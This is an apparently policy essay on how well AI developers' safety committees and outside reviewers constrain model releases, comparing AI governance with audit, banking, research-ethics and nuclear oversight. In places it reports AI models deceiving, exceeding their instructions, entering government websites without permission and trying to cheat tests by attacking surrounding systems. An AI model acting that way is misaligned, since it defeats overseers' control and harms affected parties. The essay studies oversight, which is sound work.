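A regulator can set requirements before anything goes wrong. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The European Union's AI Act covers similar companies, and a Code of Practice describes one way to comply with it.

| | SB 53 | AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | Developers of the largest models with more than $500 million in yearly revenue | Providers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk |
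| Internal oversight | Publish and follow a framework that describes the company's own governance practices | Under the Code, give oversight to a board committee or similar body, name who owns each risk, and arrange independent assurance such as internal audit |
| Resources | No specific requirement | Enough staff, money, information and computing power for those roles |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Under the Code, report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
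| Largest penalty | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 does not require a safety committee. A developer has to describe its internal governance, but that can be an office with one part-time employee. Large developers must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. This gives officials some information about unreleased models, which is where the Hugging Face attack began.

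The $1 million penalty is tiny for companies of this size. It is one ten-thousandth of the $10 billion that the developer in the earlier example gained by releasing a model early. SB 53 could matter more through the Delaware courts. If a developer breaks its published framework, it breaks the law, and directors who knowingly let that happen lose the protection that helped the SolarWinds board. Shareholders could then use a $1 million violation to support a much larger claim.

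The European rules are better designed to make a committee effective. The Code separates the people who take risks from those who check them, and it covers the resources that OpenAI's committee may lack. The European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and restrict its sale, and it has had the power to fine developers of these models since August 2026. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, which is less than the $10 billion gain but large enough for a chief financial officer to take into account.

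Companies can decline to sign the Code if they show another way to comply with the Act, as Meta has chosen to do. A signatory can also choose which body is responsible for oversight, and OpenAI chose the board of its Irish subsidiary. Pressure from the Commission on that board may not strengthen OpenAI's safety committee in California.

### The White House accord

The federal government has so far relied on promises. The accord that six companies signed at the White House on September 29, 2026 initially set no deadlines. The companies and the administration's AI task force have since agreed on some (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

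By December 31, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by that date to review its compliance.

Under the deadlines for the last two commitments, a company could adopt its standards on January 31 and have its committee review compliance the same day, when there would be almost nothing to review. A second review six months later would be more informative, but the published deadlines do not include one.

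The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline. Each company will choose its auditor, write the standards and select the directors who judge whether it has met them. None of the companies has publicly promised to send an auditor's serious findings to the committee before sending them to management.

Still, the accord could help modestly. A developer without an independent board committee would have to create one or admit that it had missed the target. An auditor who reported to the committee would give part-time directors a badly needed second account of the same events.

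### What an invited reviewer can find

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how useful that second account can be. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. In its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. It gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

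That difference is very important to a board committee. If the safeguards keep the risk low, the directors can reasonably expect a somewhat better model to be safe too, but if only the model's limits do, each improvement raises the risk. A director who read only Anthropic's conclusion could easily have drawn the wrong lesson from it, even though it was correct.

METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. It had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made it think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not check these examples, but they at least learned that the omitted evidence made the company look worse.

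The next review covered how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR used internal data to estimate that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

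This may be a good reason for the redactions, since telling every rival how to move faster would be unlikely to improve safety. But it is also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot tell whether the company redacted more than the reason justifies. A member of the company's board committee or its trust could read the unredacted version and publish a short statement on whether the redactions hid anything that would change METR's conclusions. METR and the public would then not have to rely only on management's word.

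Five days after the second review appeared, Anthropic announced that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. The review may have influenced the announcement, but METR had no power to require it, and Anthropic could invite a different reviewer next time if it disliked the result.

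### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI is trying a closer arrangement. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced on November 16 that staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would work inside the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says a team of six will spend four months examining training, tests and internal use for signs that models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch behaviour such as deception.

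These are serious investigations by people who know the subject. They would also cover internal use, which was the weak point in July. But the access falls short of what Sam Altman had promised, even though Mowshowitz thinks the scheme plausibly satisfies the White House accord (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026).

Apollo Research negotiated the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work. This right helps readers judge its findings. For example, if an assessor found no problem but reported that OpenAI had denied it access to half the relevant records, readers would know to give the result little weight.

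Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. Security researchers often give software companies 90 days for the same purpose, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. A fixed deadline works well because, without one, a company could keep a finding private for as long as it claimed to be working on a solution. The safety committee, however, should learn of findings immediately, since telling five directors about a flaw does not reveal it to attackers.

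### A standards body without a government behind it

The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could give these reviewers common rules. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reports that the three companies hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027, but without government oversight.

If the authority required every member company to test models in the same way, a safety committee could compare its own company with the others. At present, a director who asks whether a safeguard is normal in the industry has to rely largely on what managers tell them and on public documents. The authority could also make it harder for a company to find a more lenient assessor after a bad result.

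The new authority's power to punish is much less clear. FINRA, the stockbrokers' body it is modelled on, can expel a broker, and American law bars most expelled brokers from dealing with the public. An AI developer that left the authority could apparently keep selling its models the next day. Members would be most reluctant to enforce a rule against any of the three largest companies, which founded the authority.

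### Do committees keep regulators away?

An outside check can make a committee stronger because the committee depends on the company for its seats, staff and information, and a regulator does not depend on the company in that way. But a regulator usually learns of a danger much later than the committee, which can learn of it while there is still time to act.

OpenAI's chief executive, for example, can overrule the company's Safety Advisory Group, which is made up of staff. California could require OpenAI to tell the attorney general within a day whenever he did so. The attorney general would not need to understand the model that quickly. The chief executive would know that someone outside the company had the date, the objection and his reasons, and he might agree to a six-week restriction that he would otherwise have refused. Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation included the same safeguard.

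Critics fear that a company creates a committee so that legislators will leave it alone. The history of the White House accord offers some evidence for this. Duball describes the accord as a stopgap for federal legislation, which President Trump opposes. The companies also helped write the commitments by which the government now judges them. Duball's later article cites a Semafor report that Mark Zuckerberg circulated an early version before the president met the chief executives.

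The evidence is mixed. *OpenAI Report Card* says that after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI wrote to California's governor asking for stronger rules under SB 53, including shutdown controls and independent audits. A company that wanted only to keep regulators away probably would not have asked for these. OpenAI may have expected new rules anyway and wanted to influence them, but the public would still get independent audits if California adopted them.

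The economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett examined the general problem in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000). In their model, companies restrain themselves just enough that campaigning for a law isn't worth the public's trouble. Both sides can gain from this, because the public gets some protection without a political fight. Consistent with the model, they found that American companies reduced toxic emissions faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups, which suggests that companies showed more voluntary restraint where the threat of a law was more credible.

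The same bargain is riskier for AI. People can measure the chemicals in a river, but they cannot see whether a safety committee asked hard questions or approved a model in ten minutes. They may stop campaigning in return for protection they never receive. Legislators can avoid this by giving a company no credit for having a committee until it publishes what the committee reviewed, what it changed and how often management overruled its advisers. The reviews planned for January 2027 are an early chance to ask all six companies for this information.

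## What have these bodies done when safety and commercial aims conflicted?

AI developers publish little about how their committees act, so most of what outsiders know comes from resignations, press reports and court testimony. The useful questions in each case are what the company stood to lose, who decided, what the oversight body did and what happened afterwards.

### Google's council and Axon's board

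Google announced its Advanced Technology External Advisory Council on March 26, 2019. The eight outside members were supposed to meet four times that year and advise the company on subjects such as face recognition. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google dissolved the council on April 4, before it had ever met.

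Google had little revenue at stake, and the dispute was over the council's membership, not a product. So the case doesn't show whether the council would have restrained Google. But management could abolish the council at will, and did so in nine days with a short announcement.

Axon, which makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, set up an AI ethics board in 2018. The next year the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, partly because the technology was unreliable, and Axon agreed. The company gave up little by waiting, because the product did not yet work well.

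In the spring of 2022, Axon's AI ethics board voted 8 to 4 against even a small police trial of drones that carried Tasers. On May 24, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Nine days later, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a far more ambitious plan than the trial the board had opposed. Smith paused the project on June 5 amid heavy criticism, and nine board members announced their resignations the next day.

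Public criticism and the resignation of most of his ethics advisers stopped Smith, at least for a while, after the board's vote had failed to. But members can resign only once, and Axon then had to find new advisers, who knew what had happened to the previous ones. Axon had also accepted advice against putting face recognition on its body cameras, but in December 2025 police in Edmonton, Canada, began testing it on them.

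### OpenAI's board dismisses Sam Altman

Unlike those advisers, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit had full legal authority over the company in 2023. On November 17, four of its six directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, and investors were preparing to buy employees' shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and most of the four directors who had removed him left the board. One of them, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had changed sides. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *In a trial pitting him against Elon Musk* (2026) reports his testimony that he signed a letter supporting Altman's return to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

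An independent review found that a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, prompted the OpenAI board to dismiss Sam Altman, as Stokel-Walker notes, although people often describe the episode as a safety board losing to commercial interests. The finding calls for some caution because the law firm WilmerHale carried out the review for a committee of the new board, and OpenAI published only a summary. Still, the main participants largely agree with it. Altman testified in 2026 that there had been "misunderstandings and a breakdown of trust" but that he had not tried to deceive the board, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, testified that there was no single cause. Newsday quotes her describing a pattern related to "his honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight".

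Trust and safety are hard to separate here, because part-time directors can judge a model's safety only if they can believe what the chief executive tells them. Toner said in 2024 that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's safety processes. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) describes similar testimony from Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. Murati said Altman had told her that the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. She answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth.

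The episode is good evidence that legal power is not enough when employees and investors can make using it ruinous. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a committee blocked a dangerous model. The directors dismissed a popular chief executive and gave his staff one vague sentence of explanation. A committee that halted a launch and showed employees the test results might get much more support, because they could see the reason for the decision and would only have to accept a delay.

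### The committee's two formal delays

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has used its power over releases at least twice. In an Associated Press interview carried by Fortune in November 2025, its chair, Zico Kolter, would not say whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. Six months later he had to answer under oath in *Musk v. Altman*, the lawsuit in which Elon Musk accused OpenAI of betraying its nonprofit origins.

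Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript of May 12, 2026, in which Kolter said there had been "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions, the committee's requests for more data before a final review had also ended up delaying a model. He also said the committee had met no pushback when it used its authority.

Kolter's testimony is the best evidence so far that a safety committee at an AI developer has changed anything. He had a reason to present his own committee favourably, and OpenAI benefited in the case from looking well governed, but he was under oath and his claim was fairly modest. The committee had been independent of management for about 20 months, during which OpenAI released more than a dozen significant models. Two formal delays in that time would mean that delays were uncommon.

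The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long, or because of what dangers. One of the models may have been OpenAI's first open-weight model in years, whose weights anyone could download. Altman postponed it in July 2025, saying OpenAI needed more time for safety tests, and the company released it that August. Nobody has confirmed that the committee was involved.

Kolter's remark about requests for data may matter more than the two formal delays. If an unanswered request was enough to delay a model, OpenAI seems in practice to wait for the committee to finish, whatever the unpublished contract requires. But OpenAI could abandon this practice more easily than a written rule, and the committee might not find out until a launch was both urgent and dangerous.

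The lack of pushback is harder to interpret because the testimony is consistent with two explanations. Managers may respect the committee enough to accept a disruptive delay without complaint, or the committee may have asked only for delays that barely affected the managers' plans, such as three extra days when the engineers were already behind schedule.

The committee has had no visible effect on some other decisions. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* lists three safety teams that OpenAI has broken up: superalignment, AGI readiness and preparedness. The second and third reorganisations came after the committee became independent. OpenAI disputes the third, and the committee may have thought the changes sensible. If it objected, it either failed to stop them or accepted a compromise that is not public.

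### Mythos and GPT-5.6

In the spring of 2026, Anthropic offered Mythos, a model with exceptional hacking ability, only to a limited group of organisations. The trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust reportedly encouraged this restriction. It probably cost Anthropic money, because the company gave up sales to everyone else, at least for a time.

Anthropic made the decision itself, since the trustees had no authority to order a limited release. If its leaders were undecided, the trustees' advice may have strongly influenced them, because the trustees could replace most of the board. If the leaders had already chosen a limited release, the trustees merely agreed with them. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to be selective, since large companies and security firms would pay well for early access and a general launch would have used a great deal of computing power.

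The US government soon put similar limits on one of OpenAI's models. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported in June that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wanted all relevant parts of the government to test and approve GPT-5.6 before its release. A source told Axios that officials intervened because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed to begin with a small set of customers the government had approved in advance. According to the WIRED article *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*, a person familiar with the company's thinking said OpenAI was unhappy about the restriction but expected it to be temporary.

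In June, OpenAI's management reportedly accepted a delay it did not want. The pressure came from a government that had many ways to make things difficult for the company, although the government's testing programme was officially voluntary. No internal committee is known to have restricted a model despite similar opposition from management.

### The August pause

OpenAI showed greater restraint in August 2026, when it paused some of its work. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the company had never before paused any AI development over safety. Straight after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters. It paused more work in August because Astra might have Critical hacking ability, although Astra had played no part in the attack.

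OpenAI wrote that the new security measures had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Fortune that the computing power used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. Lost time was a bigger worry, because OpenAI was slowing down while its closest rival, Anthropic, carried on. Anthropic had said that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing to go public and might now release models on different schedules.

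Public evidence suggests that OpenAI's management decided to slow Astra's release, acting on test results from its staff. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as a requirement of the Preparedness Framework. Altman defended it publicly, writing that OpenAI had "always said we would take action" if a model's capabilities outran safety work. The chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained it to reporters.

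Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the committee did, because the company's August statements do not mention it. The committee could have pressed for the pause in private or heard about the decision afterwards.

On September 3, less than four weeks after announcing the slowdown, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) called it the company's most capable broadly deployed model. Axios' *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026) reports that a limited set of organisations got it first, with paying ChatGPT customers to follow within days. OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers.

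The delay seems to have made the release safer. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of hacking requests designed to get around its safeguards, compared with 59% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also gave both models very hard tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. Some of this improvement came from research that began long before August, so the delay does not explain all of it. Astra still complied with about one in twelve of the hacking requests, which left OpenAI's other protections to stop them.

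This was the first release of a model at the Critical level, so it was an obvious case for the committee to judge. OpenAI wrote on September 1 that it believed the safeguards were good enough for release, but it did not say whether the committee had been consulted or had agreed.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

Less than four weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI held back its successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers had raised concerns about the model. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, but also more likely to do things nobody had authorised. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) also reports that it did not stay within the scope of its tasks. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like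 a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that it was more prone to deception than earlier models, and that OpenAI had planned to release it in October.

Here staff seem to have taken the initiative, with management agreeing. The Associated Press does not mention the Safety and Security Committee, and Jackson calls the decision "seemingly unilateral", meaning that OpenAI made it without any outside authority. The committee could have taken part without either source knowing.

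OpenAI deserves credit for withholding a deceptive model after its researchers found the problem and their managers listened. But the company gave up less than it might have, because it already had a new product to sell in GPT-6 Astra, released 25 days earlier. The announcement also came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and a White House meeting on AI safety, when appearing careful was unusually valuable. A week earlier, the company had paused training of its most advanced models for a second time, after disclosing that its agents had exceeded their instructions and, among other things, entered government websites without permission. Releasing a model known for exceeding its instructions would then have been very hard to defend.

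OpenAI did not become more cautious about everything. On September 29, the day after the announcement, it added a section to GPT-6 Astra's safety documentation about Dots, always-on personal agents that run on that model (OpenAI, 2026). The company had judged GPT-6 Astra much better than GPT-6.1 at staying within limits, so the two decisions are consistent. But an agent that works all day has many more chances to go wrong than a chatbot, and a committee that considered only new models might not have reviewed Dots at all. By mid-November OpenAI's leading public model was GPT-6.2 Astra, so customers waited less than seven weeks past the start of October for a newer model.

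Jackson thinks OpenAI was probably right to hold the model back but objects to a private company making such a choice. That objection is stronger for the release of GPT-6.2, because OpenAI decided the remaining danger was acceptable and the public had no more say than in September.

### What would count as strong evidence?

These cases are a poor sample of what committees do. Companies have good reason to announce a pause that makes them look responsible and to keep quiet about a warning they ignored. Effective restraint can also go unseen, as when a manager drops a risky plan before any vote. Kolter's testimony about requests for data is rare evidence of a committee's informal influence.

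A delay that management also wanted is weak evidence of a committee's power, because it would probably have happened anyway. The strongest evidence would be a costly decision that a committee imposed against management's wishes and that was not reversed. Every known case lacks at least one of these elements.

| Case | Costly for the company? | Against management's wishes? | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
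| Axon board's vote on Taser drones, 2022 | Unclear | Yes | No, until public criticism |
| OpenAI board's dismissal of Altman, 2023 | Extremely | Yes | No |
| OpenAI committee's two formal delays | Unknown | Kolter reported no pushback | Apparently |
| Anthropic's limited release of Mythos, 2026 | Probably | Unknown | Yes, at first |
| Government limits on GPT-5.6, 2026 | Probably | Reportedly | Yes, but no committee imposed them |
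| OpenAI's August pause, 2026 | Yes | No | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Somewhat | No | Yes |

An example with invented numbers shows how much the kinds of evidence differ. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50% chance that a committee is strong, meaning it could really overrule management. In any year, the observer puts the chance of seeing a pause that management supports at 60% if the committee is strong and 50% if it is weak. The chance of seeing a contested decision that holds is much lower, at 20% for a strong committee and 2% for a weak one.

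- **The observer sees a pause that management supports.** The chance that the committee is strong rises from 50% to only about 55%.
- **The observer sees a contested decision that holds.** The chance rises to about 91%.
- **A year passes without a contested decision.** The chance falls to about 45%.

The August pause belongs in the first group, so it should barely change anyone's opinion of OpenAI's committee, even if it greatly improves their opinion of the company's managers. The last result should make critics more cautious. Even strong committees seldom need to overrule anyone, so a year without an overruling is only slight evidence of weakness. Several such years in a row would be more worrying if the developer was releasing dangerous models and its managers were under heavy commercial pressure.

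A convincing case might be one in which OpenAI's committee orders a six-week hold on the company's most important model a month before the company sells shares to the public. Altman objects in writing because the delay could cut the share price, but the committee insists, and the model stays off the market until the safeguards improve. A year later, the members who voted for the hold still have their seats, and the committee has the same powers. The year afterward matters because management could accept one defeat and then make sure it never happened again.

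OpenAI may already have such a case. One of Kolter's two delays would come close if it lasted for weeks and managers argued against it before giving way. He said there was no pushback when the committee used its authority, which makes this less likely, but managers could have argued earlier. OpenAI could clear this up by publishing the length of each delay, the reason for it and what management originally proposed. The state officials who have subpoenaed the company may be able to find out without its cooperation.

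Winning a contested decision would show that a committee had power, but not that it used that power well. It might, for example, have held back a safe model that hospitals needed. To judge the decision, outsiders would need to know what the tests found and whether any delay made the model safer.

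## How well have similar committees worked in other industries?

AI safety committees have a short record, but companies have used similar bodies for decades to check accounts, limit bank losses, review medical experiments and inspect nuclear plants. Even in industries with hundreds of companies to compare, it is hard to show that the committees reduced accidents, because careful companies are more likely to set up strong committees and would probably have had fewer accidents anyway. The most informative studies therefore look at companies that a new rule forced to change their committees.

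### Audit committees and false accounts

An audit committee is a group of directors who oversee a company's financial reports and deal with its outside auditors. Like a safety committee, it depends on managers who know more than it does and may gain by hiding bad news.

In 1996 the accounting researcher Mark Beasley compared 75 American companies caught in financial statement fraud with 75 similar companies that were not. Outsiders held about 65% of board seats at the companies with no known fraud and 50% at the others, but having an audit committee made no significant difference to the likelihood of fraud. The study could include only discovered frauds. Outside directors may also avoid companies that look dishonest, which would produce the same pattern even if they prevented no fraud.

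Klein (2002), in *Audit committee, board of director characteristics, and earnings management*, looked for milder manipulation at ordinary companies. Reported profit includes accruals, such as sales that customers have not yet paid for, and managers have some freedom in estimating them. Klein predicted each company's normal accruals from its sales growth, its property, and data from other companies in its industry, then treated the difference between predicted and reported accruals as a sign of manipulation. For example, if the formula predicts accruals of 5% of assets and a company reports 8%, the extra three percentage points are suspicious.

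Companies whose audit committees were more independent had smaller unexplained accruals, and the difference was largest where outsiders were a minority. An earlier version, Klein (2000), used 687 observations of large American companies and found an effect only where outsiders were a minority. Committees made up entirely of independent directors did no better than the rest. The independence of the whole board mattered in the 2002 version but not in the 2000 version, so that result seems fragile. Unexplained accruals can also be legitimate, for instance when a company changes its business.

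In December 1999, American stock exchanges began to require audit committees of at least three directors, all independent, and Congress put the requirement into the Sarbanes–Oxley Act in 2002. Kim and Klein (2017), in a paper on whether the exchanges' new rule benefited investors, studied 1,122 companies. They checked whether share prices rose as the rule approached, and whether companies that had to change then improved their reporting more than companies that already complied. They found no benefit on either measure.

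Independence may still be useful. The exchanges already required most committee members at large companies to be independent, although they had not defined the word, so the new rule mainly tested the effect of going from a majority to all members. *The Triangular Relationship Between Audit Committee Characteristics, Audit Input and Financial Reporting* reached a more favourable conclusion about Sarbanes–Oxley. It found that companies that had to change their committees spent more on audits and improved more on restatements, which are corrections to published accounts, than companies that already complied. But the act changed much else at the same time, and companies with weak committees may have had more to gain from all the changes.

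These studies suggest that the number of insiders on a committee matters most when they can outvote everyone else. Six of the nine members of OpenAI's original safety committee worked for the company, including its chief executive. Removing them in September 2024 was probably a bigger improvement than excluding one last insider from a mostly independent committee would be. Kim and Klein found that about 2% of companies, including Apple and Costco, used an exception to keep a director who was not independent, citing experience and expertise.

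### Bank risk committees

Banks offer a closer comparison, because their committees also deal with rare and very large losses. Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 American bank holding companies, which together held 78% of the banking system's assets in 2007. They built an index of how strong and independent each bank's risk managers were, based on factors such as the chief risk officer's importance within the bank and the financial experience of the directors who oversaw risk.

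They then compared the banks' scores before the financial crisis with their performance in 2007 and 2008. Their main measure was tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days. A bank one standard deviation higher on the index had about 11% less tail risk, so if the typical bank lost 10% on its worst days, this bank would have lost about 8.9%. Banks with higher scores also had fewer bad loans and earned better returns.

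Ellul and Yerramilli warn against relying on the exact size of these effects, and they accept that a cautious culture could produce both strong controls and low risk. One of their own findings supports that explanation. Banks that suffered most in the Russian financial crisis of 1998 did not strengthen their controls more than other banks afterwards, as they might have if they had learned from it. But when the researchers compared each bank with itself in other years, stronger controls were still followed by lower risk. A fixed culture cannot explain that result, though a change of attitude among a bank's leaders could.

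The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 required larger banks to have a risk committee of directors, and the largest to have a chief risk officer as well. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk* (Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues, 2019) compared banks that had to add these with banks that already had them, and banks just above the $10 billion size threshold for a committee with banks just below it. The committees and risk officers had no clear effect on bank risk.

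The researchers later extended their data to 2018 and ran 120 versions of the analysis. *What Dodd-Frank Tells Us About the Impact of Risk Oversight Functions* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2023) reports that risk fell significantly in 3% of them, rose significantly in 14%, and showed no significant change in the other 83%. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about 2.5% in each direction, so the few favourable results mean very little. The unfavourable ones are harder to dismiss, but the 120 versions use overlapping data, so they are not 120 separate pieces of evidence.

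The study by Balasubramanyan and colleagues offers stronger evidence of cause and effect than Ellul and Yerramilli's, but it answers a narrower question. It measured whether a bank had a risk committee and a chief risk officer, while Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong the bank's risk managers were. A bank can hire a chief risk officer and ignore the advice. If banks do this, both results would be correct, and a law that required only the committee would achieve little. *Risk governance*, another study of American banks, is consistent with this explanation because it links performance and tail risk to boards' practice of setting limits on how much risk the bank will take.

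Some oversight may make things worse. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, cited by Balasubramanyan and colleagues, found that banks took more risk with derivatives after hiring a chief risk officer. They attribute the change to "moral licensing", in which people who have done something responsible feel freer to be reckless. This is evidence from one industry that a safety committee could make managers less careful.

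The White House accord calls for AI developers to have an independent board committee by the end of January 2027. The evidence from banking gives little reason to expect that this step alone will make models safer. Developers that wanted a committee already have one, and the rest can comply as a reluctant bank might, by appointing a few qualified directors and giving them no influence.

### Research ethics boards

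In the United States, researchers generally cannot start a drug trial on people until a research ethics board, called an institutional review board, approves it. Critics want AI safety committees to have the same kind of power. Many boards belong to the university or hospital that employs the researchers, which makes them internal committees. Others are independent businesses that charge for each review.

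*Human Subjects Research* (Kutz, 2009) describes an undercover test of independent review boards by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Investigators invented a surgical device, a company to make it and a researcher with a forged medical licence, then sent three boards a plan to test the device on people.

Two of the boards asked such detailed questions that the investigators gave up. One of their members called the study the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". The remaining board judged it "probably very safe" and approved it unanimously after minor edits. The investigators had told this board that the Food and Drug Administration had already cleared the device, and nobody there checked the agency's public database. ProPublica identified the board as Coast IRB, a Colorado company, which later closed.

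GAO also set up a fake ethics board that had a mailbox instead of an office, and advertised it with the words "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a plan to add a clinic to a trial involving invasive surgery, and five others made inquiries.

One approval out of three is a poor estimate of how often boards fail, especially since GAO chose boards with relatively light paperwork. But a dishonest company would choose the same way, and the two careful boards could not have protected patients from a company free to go to the careless one.

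Scholars had argued about this risk three years earlier. In *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel pointed out that no data connected a board's profit status with the quality of its reviews. Lemmens and Elliott (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, replied that a board has a conflict of interest when the company it reviews is its client, and that the conflict is worse if the client can go elsewhere. University boards face some of this pressure too. One interviewee in the study *Members of the Same Club*, who worked with a board, said that from a business perspective "faster turn-around pays off", provided the quality did not suffer.

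There is still little data. GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023) reports that independent boards conducted 25% of reviews of experimental drug research in 2012 and 48% in 2021. FDA inspectors reached their most serious finding in 7% of inspections of independent boards, compared with 4% of inspections overall. The difference is weak support for Lemmens and Elliott, because inspectors mostly found fault with minutes and written procedures, which are poor evidence of whether a board would notice a dangerous trial. GAO also found that neither federal agency responsible for the boards had ever assessed how well the boards protect people.

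The risk that an AI developer will shop around for a lenient reviewer applies more to outside assessors than to its own safety committee. A developer cannot switch to another company's committee, but it can replace the members of its own.

GAO's method would also work on AI safety committees. A state regulator could arrange for a developer's committee to review a file on an invented model along with its real cases. The file's test results would contain hidden evidence of a serious danger. If the committee approved the model, nobody would be hurt, and the directors would learn what they had missed. The regulator would learn more about the committee's judgment from ten such files over several years than from its members' biographies.

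### The nuclear industry's inspectors

The most encouraging example is the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which American utilities founded in 1979, months after a reactor at Three Mile Island partly melted down. The political scientist Joseph Rees's history of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the utilities' fear that another accident at any plant would turn the public and the government against all of them. Each company therefore had a reason to care how well the others ran their reactors.

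The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) sends teams to each plant roughly every two years, including experienced staff from other utilities who watch the operators at work and know the usual shortcuts. INPO then grades the plant from 1 to 5. It keeps the grades from the public but shares them with the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run plant has to face colleagues who know about it. The industry's mutual insurer has also used the grades when setting premiums.

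The law also gives each utility a financial stake in the safety of plants it does not own. Under the Price-Anderson Act, if an accident causes more damage than the plant's own insurance covers (now $500 million), the owners of all the other large reactors must help pay. Each can owe up to about $158 million per reactor, plus a surcharge.

American reactors became much more reliable. Annual unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from roughly seven per reactor in 1980 to about one or fewer by the late 1990s. It is hard to say how much INPO contributed, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, became stricter over the same period, and there was no group of American reactors outside INPO for comparison.

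Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO depended on the NRC. INPO criticised the plant for years, but the directors of its owner, Philadelphia Electric, ignored the criticism until the NRC closed the plant. The NRC ordered the shutdown in March 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then used its knowledge of the company to warn the directors that management's recovery plans were inadequate, which helped lead to the top executives' departure soon afterwards.

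An industry safety group and a government regulator can both miss a serious danger. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The damage had built up over years, while the industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) were both visiting the plant.

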